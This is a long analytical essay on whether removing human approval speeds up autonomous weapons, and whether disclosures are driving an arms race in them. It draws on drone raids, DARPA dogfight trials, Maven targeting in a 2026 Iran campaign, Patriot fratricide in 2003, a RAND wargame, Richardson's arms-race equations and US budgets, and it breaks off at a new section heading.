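Suppose forty attack drones will reach a base within 120 seconds, and an operator takes 10 seconds to check each one and approve a shot, while software takes 2.

| Who approves | Seconds per drone | Drones cleared in 120 seconds | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 10 | 12 | No |
| Four operators | 10 | 48 | Yes |
| Software | 2 | 60 | Yes |

Either the software or three more operators would save the base. An army short of trained people, or a small ship with no room for them, has a better reason to choose the software.

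Operators could also approve targets in groups. If the forty drones fly in four formations and an operator needs 20 seconds to check each formation, one person can approve all forty targets in 80 seconds. Under the Pentagon's directive, the operator would still have selected the targets.

The example also depends on the base having enough guns. If the guns can fire at only 20 drones in two minutes, clearing 60 is no better than clearing 20, and the commander should spend his money on more guns.

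More operators can approve more shots per minute, but they can't make a single approval quicker. If a missile will hit in six seconds and each operator needs ten to approve a shot, even a hundred operators will be too late. In January 2024 the USS Gravely, an American destroyer in the Red Sea, used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile. A missile flying a little slower than sound covers that mile in five or six seconds.

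Large drone raids usually leave more time. Ukraine's air force counted more than 800 drones and decoys in a Russian attack on the night of 6 to 7 September 2025. Over eight hours, that would average about one every 36 seconds across the country. One city may face dozens at once, but a propeller-driven Shahed can take an hour or more to reach its target. That is slow enough for Ukraine's newer interceptors, whose operators still choose each Shahed and order the attack.

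### An attack that takes an hour

Suppose an army needs 60 minutes to destroy a rocket launcher, from first sighting to impact, and human approval takes two of those minutes. Removing that step would save about 3% of the time. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, removing a step that takes a share *p* of the total time makes the whole process 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Here *p* is 1/30, so the attack becomes about 1.03 times as fast.

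But suppose software finds the launcher sooner and an armed drone is already overhead, so that everything except approval takes three minutes instead of 58. Approval then takes two of the five minutes, or 40%, and removing it makes the attack 1.67 times as fast. Armies are automating the other steps, which strengthens the case for removing people.

The saving is still only two minutes in both cases, and whether it matters depends on how long the launcher stays in place. If its crew will drive away in four minutes, a three-minute attack hits it and a five-minute attack misses. If the crew will stay for twenty minutes, both attacks hit. The saving also makes no difference against a fuel depot, which will still be there the next day.

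The quadcopters in the reported test near Bakhmut spent about ten minutes flying to the front. Waiting ten seconds for human approval would have added less than 2% to that time, so speed can't have been the main reason to use them. Jamming is a separate and probably better reason to let such drones choose their own targets.

### The dogfight trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights between AI programs from eight teams. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot and won all five rounds. It was very good at firing its gun head-on in the instant the two aircraft passed each other, a shot that American pilots avoid in training because the aircraft might collide.

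The simulation favoured the program, which always knew exactly where its opponent was. A pilot in a real aircraft has to find the opponent first, using sensors that can be wrong. The contest also used only guns, while most modern air combat begins with missiles at distances where the pilots can't see each other.

Engineers have since moved this kind of software into real aircraft. In September 2023, an AI-controlled fighter, the X-62A, flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 over California. DARPA said that the safety pilots on board never had to take over, but did not say who won. In 2025, Sweden's Saab and Germany's Helsing let an AI program fly a Gripen fighter in practice engagements beyond visual range. The program signaled when to fire, and the pilot decided whether to do so.

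These trials are good evidence that software can fly a fighter at least as quickly as a person can, but they only weakly support the case for autonomous weapons, because somebody had chosen the opponent before the fight began. An air force could let software fly and aim while still requiring a person to approve the target, which would take a few seconds before the dogfight starts. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* accepts that machines can outfly and outshoot people, but says deterrence depends on a human ability to imagine what comes next.

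### A thousand targets in Iran

Proponents of speed now most often quote a number from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command claimed more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces used Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first-day total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

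"Tenfold" is hard to check. It implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, but Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) reports that American forces opened the 1991 war against Iraq with strikes on 150. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Israel had already claimed 1,600 targets in one day in Lebanon in September 2024, but it had its own AI system for finding targets, so Israel's figure doesn't show that the Americans could have done without AI.

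Maven is a decision-support system. Its image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select that target, compare nearby aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. According to DefenseScoop, Cooper said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could cut some work from hours or days to seconds. In April he repeated that people are "always in the loop in this process" (New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026)).

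If Cooper is right, the Iran figure is evidence against the idea that human approval is the slow step, because the Americans kept that approval and struck far faster than before by saving time elsewhere. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who first ran the project behind Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS also cites evidence of a saving in labour, from an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff.

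The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command gave a similar example in HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury*. He said people would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to pass top secret intelligence to a drone crew. With AI tools, nine people could put the data into a form the crews were allowed to see. He described this as putting humans "on the loop", but the tools were relaying information to help aircraft avoid Iranian threats, not choosing targets.

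The later figures suggest that much of the first day's speed came from preparation. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. If about 1,000 of those were on the first day, the average for the other 37 days was about 324. Israel's rate in Lebanon also fell within a week, from 1,600 a day to 280. Planners can spend months before a war listing and approving targets, so the number hit on the first day is weak evidence of how fast anyone decided.

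### How much did the people check?

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but officers can spend much longer than that on each one because many of them can work at the same time. If an officer spent half an hour on each target, the whole list would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 officers on eight-hour shifts. A military the size of America's could easily assign that many, so if it approved targets with a glance, it did so by choice.

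Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, told *The National* that human approval could become a formality if officers simply rely on the machine. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

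The worst known error of the campaign happened on its first day, when an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps didn't show that it had long since become a school. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. It remains unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the target.

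The school strike illustrates a problem that speed can't fix. An officer with ten more minutes and the same map would have approved the same building. A different source could have helped, and software might have consulted one without slowing the decision. Some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps will flag oddities for a person to review, according to NDTV. This automation would improve the human check while leaving the decision with a person.

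### Is judgment the scarce input?

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, explain why easier analysis could make people more important. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which roughly match Boyd's four steps. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as inferring that a shape in a picture is probably a launcher. Judgment means deciding what matters, including how much risk to civilians a strike is worth. AI makes prediction easier. Just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper, an army with many more predictions needs more human judgment about what to do with them.

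They expect machines to do well or badly depending on two things, the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines do well, as in logistics | Machines are risky, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

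A proponent of speed could reply that armies often make the judgment in advance, which Goldfarb and Lindsay accept. If a commander can say exactly when a weapon should fire, one judgment can cover many attacks. This works for a ship's gun in open water, but much less well for a drone over a town.

Another reply is that their paper is from 2020, and Maven has since added large language models. One of Maven's former technology chiefs said these models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. These tasks are closer to judgment than recognising a tank is. But suggesting plans doesn't settle how many civilian deaths would be too many.

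Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to adapt. If AI becomes good at solving one problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem", by poisoning the data, hiding among civilians or stirring up moral controversy. So a fast force might win many small fights while the war drags on. This seems right, though enemies adapt to slow forces too, and an advantage that lasts six months can be worth having.

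### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The battery's crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both people aboard. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily compare what they saw with what other units saw.

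On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. The unit's officers reportedly ordered the launchers to be ready without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode.

Automation contributed to both errors, but the human role differed. In the first case, the crew approved the shot, but having a human in the loop gave no protection because the machine had misclassified the target and left them very little time. In the second, nobody seems to have made a real decision. A US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that the operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

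These deaths also show why a low error rate may not be low enough. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and Iraq's air force didn't fly at all. If every sortie had passed a Patriot battery that misidentified one friendly aircraft in 10,000, about four aircraft would have become targets. Most never came near a Patriot battery, but wherever friendly or civilian objects greatly outnumber enemy ones, a fast system has many more chances to fire on something it shouldn't than on an enemy.

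One reply is that people make the same mistakes. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an American cruiser in the Red Sea, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group after the crew mistook it for a missile. Both aviators survived. Even *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), which argues for human judgment, acknowledges human error in its title. Ramos served in a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and begins his case with a battle in 2009.

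So errors don't automatically count against the machine. But a software error, unlike a human one, can be in every copy of a weapon at once. Weapons that keep learning after deployment could make this worse, because their behaviour may change after the tests that certified them, as Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out.

### Fights that start before leaders know

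Some critics accept that autonomous weapons are faster and regard that speed as the danger. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones monitoring each other at close range in a crisis. Each must react to an attack within seconds or risk destruction. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, and the other fires back. By the time the two governments hear about the exchange of fire, each has good reason to believe that the other attacked.

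Michael Horowitz made the related argument in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that leaders who fear losing a war within hours to a faster enemy may strike first or hand more control to machines than they would like. The fear could have this effect even if the enemy's weapons turned out to be no faster.

In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) compares a fight between autonomous weapons to a stock-market crash. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, most of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. Trading programs had reacted to each other faster than anyone could follow. Exchanges now stop trading automatically when prices fall too far, but two countries at war have no equivalent authority that could pause the fighting.

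The comparison with trading programs is useful but overstates the danger from drones. A trading program can make thousands of trades in a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and usually has one warhead. An accidental battle between two swarms would probably end when the drones ran out. It would become a war only if someone sent more, and a person might still make that decision. The comparison fits cyber weapons and automatically controlled missiles better. Robert Work thought the most dangerous systems would be those that could order a pre-emptive or retaliatory strike by themselves, which he called "extraordinarily destabilizing".

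Human leaders have sometimes used the time before a strike to reconsider it. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An automatic system might have fired back within seconds.

CNAS (2021) warned that if combat moves too fast for people to keep up, leaders may lose control over how a war escalates, and ending it could become much more complicated. A ceasefire stops autonomous weapons only once they receive the order. A drone without a radio link can't receive it and could keep attacking until its battery runs out, which would happen fairly soon.

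AI could also start a war by mistake for reasons other than speed. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists several. For example, planners might rely on brittle recommendations from a program they don't understand, or governments might misjudge the balance of power because they can't tell how capable a rival's AI is. Keeping a human in the loop on every weapon would not remove either danger.

### RAND's wargame

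RAND, an American research organisation, tested some of these fears in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future crisis in East Asia, in which all sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa article describes the moves:

1. The United States used a cyber attack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system. It had little effect, because the carrier wasn't modern enough to depend on the system.
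2. American and Japanese ships exercised near the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on fully autonomous. China only watched.
3. On its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
5. The Americans and Japanese sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. They then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew, causing the first deaths.
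6. China attacked both fleets with missiles. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said that they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In this sequence, though, misunderstanding looks at least as important. Nobody could interpret the one-ship blockade, and the Chinese players may have thought that sinking a ship with no crew was a small step. A slower machine giving the same strange advice would have caused the same confusion.

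The game also gives some support to the other side. The Americans and Japanese mostly left decisions to people and put machines at risk. RAND considers this the less dangerous combination, since people can stop and think, and losing a machine doesn't oblige anyone to retaliate. China did the reverse, with machines advising and sailors at risk. But China chose when to escalate, and its opponents spent most of the game reacting. If real governments concluded that China's approach gave it this advantage, the more careful side would feel pressure to become less careful.

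A single game can't establish much of this, and RAND called the work exploratory. Other players might have ignored the AI's advice about the blockade, and without a second game that ran the same crisis with ordinary weapons, we can't say what autonomy changed. The technology in the game also didn't exist, so the designers had to assume how fast it would be. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) has the same problem, because it compared remotely operated and autonomous vehicles by changing the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game. Such games can't measure an advantage in speed, though they can explore what would follow from one.

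Players in RAND's crisis game changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve. A real government that wanted to send this signal would have to announce the setting, so it would have a reason for openness that has little to do with winning through faster decisions.

### Can automatic defence calm a crisis?

An automatic defence can make it safer to wait. Suppose a captain sees a hostile missile boat nearby. If he has to rely on his crew's reactions, he may want to sink the boat before it fires. If he has a gun that stops most missiles without human help, he can hold his fire and give his government time to negotiate. And if the boat does fire and the gun works, no sailors die, so his government has less reason to retaliate.

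In the RAND game, the ships with fully autonomous defences provoked no response. That is one move in one game, but it fits the lack of alarm about Phalanx over more than forty years.

Defences can also make attack more attractive. A country that feels safe behind a nationwide missile defence may think it can strike first and survive retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason. A gun that protects one ship hardly raises this problem, but it has a calming effect only if it stops after shooting down the incoming missile. If the software then fires at the launcher, a false alarm can kill people on the other side, and the ship's government loses the time the gun was supposed to give it.

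### Where speed is decisive

Removing human approval can decide the outcome when a person has too little time to respond, the target is hard to mistake, and a commander can decide in advance how to respond. Missiles close to a ship, rockets fired at a tank, and some cyber attacks meet these conditions. Dozens of countries already have automatic defences against the first two. The speed argument is therefore strongest for weapons that governments bought long ago and are mostly willing to acknowledge.

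The argument that faster decisions win is weaker for weapons that search for targets. Autonomy may help against a launcher that is about to move, if the rest of the attack takes only a few minutes, and against a drone swarm too large for the available crew. Against depots, bridges and buildings, it saves almost no time. Against people, it saves a few seconds, but mistakes there are the hardest to undo, and a surrendering soldier may need those seconds.

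Whether rivals have to match a fast weapon therefore depends on what it does. A navy that faces faster missiles needs a faster defence, and a person probably can't approve every shot, but the navy doesn't necessarily need missiles that choose their own targets. However, if one side sends swarms that choose their own targets, the other may have to automate more of its defence, and the first side may then build larger swarms to overwhelm it. That would be an arms race driven by speed, though much of the buildup would be in guns and interceptors.

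Governments may also adopt autonomous weapons after a rival does because they believe that faster decisions win, correct or not. The British official who assumed that adversaries wouldn't care about keeping a human in the loop gave no figures for how much time they would gain, and the American doctrine that cites the speed of future warfare is based on a forecast. Before matching a rival's autonomous drones, a defence ministry could at least measure how much of the time its own attacks take is spent on human approval.

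## Whether disclosures are driving an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up forces faster than usual because of each other's build-up. Something counts as an arms race only if it passes three tests:

1. The states are rivals.
2. Their forces or budgets are growing unusually fast.
3. Each side is reacting to the other.

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace gave figures for the second test. As Scharre (2021) explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Wallace put the historical average growth in defence spending at 4–5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, he expected growth of more than 10%, and sometimes 20–25%. He also required that the growth be caused by the rivalry, not by domestic politics.

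Even if a competition passes all three tests, disclosures may have nothing to do with it. Rivals could be reacting to captured drones, satellite pictures or their own losses.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race with two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them as

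d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' arms, and the left-hand sides are how fast they grow. *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The burden, *a* or *b*, slows a country's arming as its own arms get more expensive. The grievance, *g* or *h*, makes a country arm even against a rival that has no arms.

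Suppose burden and grievance are both 1 on each side, and both countries react with the same strength, *k*. Their arms stop growing at 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, their arms grow without limit, because each country responds to a new weapon with more than one of its own.

A disclosure could make countries react more strongly to each other's arms, which matters most when the reaction strength is already close to 1. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the final level of arms only from 1.11 to 1.25, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the level from 5 to 10. A disclosure could also add to the grievance. If the grievance rises from 1 to 1.5 on both sides and the reaction strength is 0.5, arms still settle, but at 3 instead of 2.

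A country can react only to arms it knows about. If each side hides half its arsenal, a reaction strength of 0.9 works like 0.45, and arms settle at about 1.8. If both then reveal everything, arms climb to 10. But disclosure has no effect if each side had already guessed correctly, and it lowers arms levels if they had guessed too high, as the Americans did about Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

A single scare doesn't matter in the long run. If a minister's announcement frightens a rival into buying one extra batch of drones, and nothing else changes, both countries gradually return to the arms levels they would have reached anyway.

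Richardson's model also shows why it is risky to look at countries in pairs. With a reaction strength of 0.6, two countries settle at 2.5. If a third country joins and all three react to each other with the same strength, each faces a combined reaction of 1.2, so none of them ever settles.

*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds the time that governments take to react. If this delay is too long, arms levels that would otherwise settle can swing ever more widely. In the example above, with a burden of 1 per year, the delay limit is about 1.05 years for a reaction strength of 0.5 and 0.83 years for 0.9. The model implies that slow procurement is dangerous and quick software updates would be calming, but I would not rely on that much.

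The same equations give a limit of 1.57 years for a country that doesn't react to its rival, so much of the instability comes from a country misjudging its own burden.

Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are also hard to test. Smith points out that lobbying at home or a common third enemy can make two budgets grow together, producing the same figures as an arms race. Surveys of the research find limited evidence that countries' spending follows stable equations like these. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down after that. Spending data alone therefore can't settle the third test, so the order of events and officials' stated reasons matter more.

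### American money

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Research Service puts that at 44% more than in 2026, far above Wallace's threshold. But $350 billion of the request depended on a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. By late November the bill had little chance of passing, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Without that money, the increase is about 9% before inflation, just under the threshold.

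The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops and buys drones, grew far more, from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Nearly all of this money was also in the reconciliation request. The House bill gives the group $1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee, and the Senate's adds $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Those sums would still be several times the earlier $225.9 million.

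Despite the group's name, most of the money isn't for autonomy. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down the $53.6 billion in the reconciliation request:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

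Collaborative autonomy, which presumably means software that lets drones work as a group, gets about 8%. The true share for systems able to select their own targets could be higher or lower, because this software may not do so and some of the unmanned systems in the first row might.

Orders and deliveries show an unusual build-up of drones, but they too fail to show how many of the drones can choose what to attack. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. One startup, Vector, won an order for 5,000. The Army has delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that troops launch from aircraft or vehicles, to 11 divisions and three task forces.

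### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Pentagon has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and last added one in 2019, for space, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A team called Project Agincourt is to have the new command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

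The command doesn't exist yet. According to The National Law Review, the president can create it himself but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm its commander. Hegseth may need a new law to get the special budget and purchasing powers he wants. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would authorise a similar command, but the House hasn't agreed to it.

The Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets three near-term deadlines. By 4 December, the project team is to send instructions to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics. By 31 December, it is to confer with Congress about the new powers, and by 7 January the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

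The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", meaning the enemy spends more to stop a drone than the drone costs. A command could do this with a pilot choosing every target. The Army's plan, issued a day after the announcement, comes closer to autonomous weapons because it calls for "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. That phrase could mean launchers that pick their targets, or only launchers that drive and load themselves.

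### China, Russia and Ukraine

China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. This growth rate is above Wallace's average but below his threshold for an arms race. However, outsiders think the official figure leaves out a lot of spending. China doesn't publish what it spends on autonomous weapons.

Some evidence suggests that the United States is reacting to China. Common Dreams' *'Risks Have Intensified'* relays a New York Times report that Pentagon officials judged that the American combat drone programme was behind China's and pressed companies to speed up. Anduril, a defence startup, then began making self-flying drones in Ohio three months early. The drones resembled aircraft that China had displayed.

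This may be the best example of openness hastening a rival's build-up. But China had only displayed the aircraft, and hadn't admitted that they select their own targets. The US Air Force had also chosen Anduril to develop such a drone in 2024, so China's parade of similar aircraft in September 2025 can at most have sped up an existing programme. There is less evidence that China has reacted to American disclosures. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Hegseth's new command within hours, along with an estimate of $74 billion for American drones and drone defences, but quoted no Chinese official.

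Russia and Ukraine clearly pass the first test. SIPRI estimated that Russia's military spending rose by 38% in 2024, and that Ukraine's rose by only about 3% but equalled roughly a third of its economy. These figures mostly reflect the cost of fighting a war rather than a race in any particular weapon. The more informative change is that Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in 2024 and Russia did the same in 2025.

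Neither country publishes how many of its drones can select targets. If Serhii Beskrestnov is right, both were testing the function by the summer of 2026, but testing it doesn't amount to building up a stock of drones that have it.

| Test | United States and China | Russia and Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals? | Yes | Yes, at war |
| Unusual build-up of drones? | Yes for the United States; China's numbers are unclear | Yes |
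| Unusual build-up of autonomous weapons? | Unknown | Both testing; numbers unknown |
| Each reacting to the other? | The United States to China; little evidence of the reverse | Yes, in drones and jamming |

### The sequence of 2026

If disclosures were driving the build-up, the important decisions should come after them. The American decisions began on 9 January with three memos setting out an "AI-first" agenda (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). In April, U.S. Southern Command announced a regional command for autonomous warfare (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

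| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Pentagon memos on an "AI-first" military | Policy |
| April | US targeting doctrine foresees a possible need for autonomous systems | Policy |
| 14 April | Ukraine announces that robots and drones alone took a Russian position | Disclosure, about unmanned systems |
| 21 April | Pentagon details its request for $54.6 billion | Policy |
| 24 April | Southern Command announces its own command | Policy |
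| 29 April | Hegseth promises a smaller, subordinate command for autonomous warfare | Policy |
| 1 June | Press reports that Britain may loosen human control | Policy debate |
| 5 June | President Trump orders an update of Directive 3000.09 | Policy |
| 8 June | Ukraine announces its new interceptors | Disclosure, about terminal guidance |
| 10 June | *New Scientist* reports the 2024 test | Claim by a businessman |
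| July | Hegseth puts one manager in charge of most drone programmes | Policy |
| 31 July | Mykhailo Fedorov describes tests in Crimea | Disclosure by a former minister |
| 24 August | New York Times reports on the Zaporizhzhia strike | Attribution |
| 30 September | Hegseth announces the Autonomous Warfare Command | Policy |

Most of the American decisions came before the first public claim, on 10 June, that autonomous drones had killed people. The budget request came seven weeks earlier. American intelligence agencies may have known about the Ukrainian test before it was made public, but in that case the US government would have been reacting to the weapon rather than its disclosure.

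The Autonomous Warfare Command came later and is more ambitious than the subordinate command Hegseth promised in April. The summer's reports could have contributed to that change. However, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar proposal in its draft of the defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, the same day as the *New Scientist* story, so the story probably did not influence that proposal.

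The reasons officials have given also suggest that the disclosures are not driving an arms race. In April a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the military needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones "at cost and scale". In its budget documents, the department cited cheap drones in the hands of "near-peer competitors, rogue states and non-state actors", according to GovCIO Media. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) described the July reorganisation as part of an effort to keep pace with adversaries' drone programmes. In September Hegseth cited "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing".

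None of these explanations mentions the 2024 test, the Crimea interview or Zaporizhzhia. Officials don't always give their real reasons, but here they had little cause to hide them. The Pentagon was short of votes for its funding and could have used a rival's autonomous killings to argue for it.

Congress also did not act as the theory would predict. The Senate appropriators wrote their bill after all three reports, but it gives the autonomous warfare group only a small fraction of the request. Their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to relying on "one-time infusions of cash alone". The dispute was over how to pay, and events in Ukraine don't seem to have settled it.

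### Other causes

Jamming is probably the most important cause of growing drone autonomy in Ukraine. If it cuts the link after the pilot has chosen a target, terminal guidance can finish the attack. Jamming gives the army a reason to let drones select their own targets only when it cuts the link earlier. It therefore explains the spread of terminal guidance very well but only partly explains full autonomy.

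It also complicates the third test. Russia jams Ukraine's drones and Ukraine automates them in response, so each side is reacting to the other. But they are reacting to a countermeasure, and would do so even if neither knew of the other's autonomous weapons. Biologists call this kind of competition an arms race too. Smith quotes their example of submarines and ships, whose designers keep responding to each other even though the two vessels are very different.

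A shortage of soldiers can push an army toward autonomous weapons whether or not its rival has them. Ukraine first used ground robots mainly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. The Los Angeles Times reports that Ukraine now wants more armed robots to relieve its outnumbered infantry, though those efforts have been limited so far. Voice of America describes two successes: the capture of three Russian soldiers with a single ground robot, reported in the press in January 2026, and the position taken in April without infantry. A remotely operated robot keeps soldiers out of danger but still needs one to operate it. An army that is also short of operators has a reason to go further and let software choose the targets.

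Falling costs and commercial AI make this possible. The Zaporizhzhia drones, for example, use cheap Jetson computers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the leading AI companies are pursuing profits and aren't building weapons. Their progress would make autonomous drones cheaper even if no government disclosed having them, which in Richardson's terms lowers the burden of arming.

General rivalry would also remain. The Senate appropriators justified their bill by citing munitions shortages and the threat of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea acting together. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones if Congress refuses the extra money.

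These causes are hard to separate, but each would produce a different pattern. If jamming and manpower matter most, autonomous targeting should appear first in armies at war, whatever governments announce, while if disclosures matter most, countries at peace should change course soon after a disclosure. Events in 2026 fit the first pattern much better, although a few months may be too short for the second to appear.

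### Is it an "AI arms race"?

Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. His first objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon, so a country that adopts it in hospitals and factories isn't arming. He quotes Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that talk of an arms race "misrepresents the competition going on among countries".

This is a good objection to the phrase "AI arms race", but a weaker one to the idea of an arms race in autonomous weapons, which are weapons by definition.

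Scharre's other objection is that AI accounts for a small share of defence spending. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by whoever uses the technology best. The 2027 request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which alone would have been about 3% of the total, but most of that money also depended on the reconciliation bill.

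A small share of the budget doesn't rule out an arms race in one type of weapon, though. A million drones at $2,900 each would cost less than 0.3% of the Pentagon's 2026 budget, and a country could add autonomous targeting to them with software. Wallace's test suits battleships because no government could build many of them without the cost showing up in its accounts.

Scharre thinks the competition carries risks, but he prefers to call it a security dilemma, in which each state's steps for its own safety make others less safe. He also worries that talk of a race could lead militaries to skip tests. Because of schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

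By contrast, the United Nations and the Red Cross do use the word "race". In their joint appeal of August 2026, which the ICRC published, António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric said that "a race towards greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway". Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, added that autonomous weapons are already in use on the battlefield, according to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons*.

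They were trying to persuade governments to negotiate, and their appeal gives no spending figures and doesn't show that one state's weapons led another to build its own. But they were also describing something different from what Scharre denied, since armies can race to give weapons more autonomy without large increases in their budgets. Russia and Ukraine seem to be doing so. The evidence so far shows the United States and China competing in drones, with one side visibly trying to catch up.

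## Whether openness or a treaty could slow the competition

Disclosure might speed up a build-up, but it might also slow one if it corrects an exaggerated fear, like the American fear of Soviet missiles in the 1950s. It also gives negotiators figures on which to base limits. The first Soviet-American talks on strategic arms, which ended in 1972, relied largely on American figures for Soviet missiles, because satellites had photographed the silos. Satellites can't count the drones that select their own targets, so governments would have to supply the figures for their own weapons in talks on autonomous weapons.

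### When openness calms a rival

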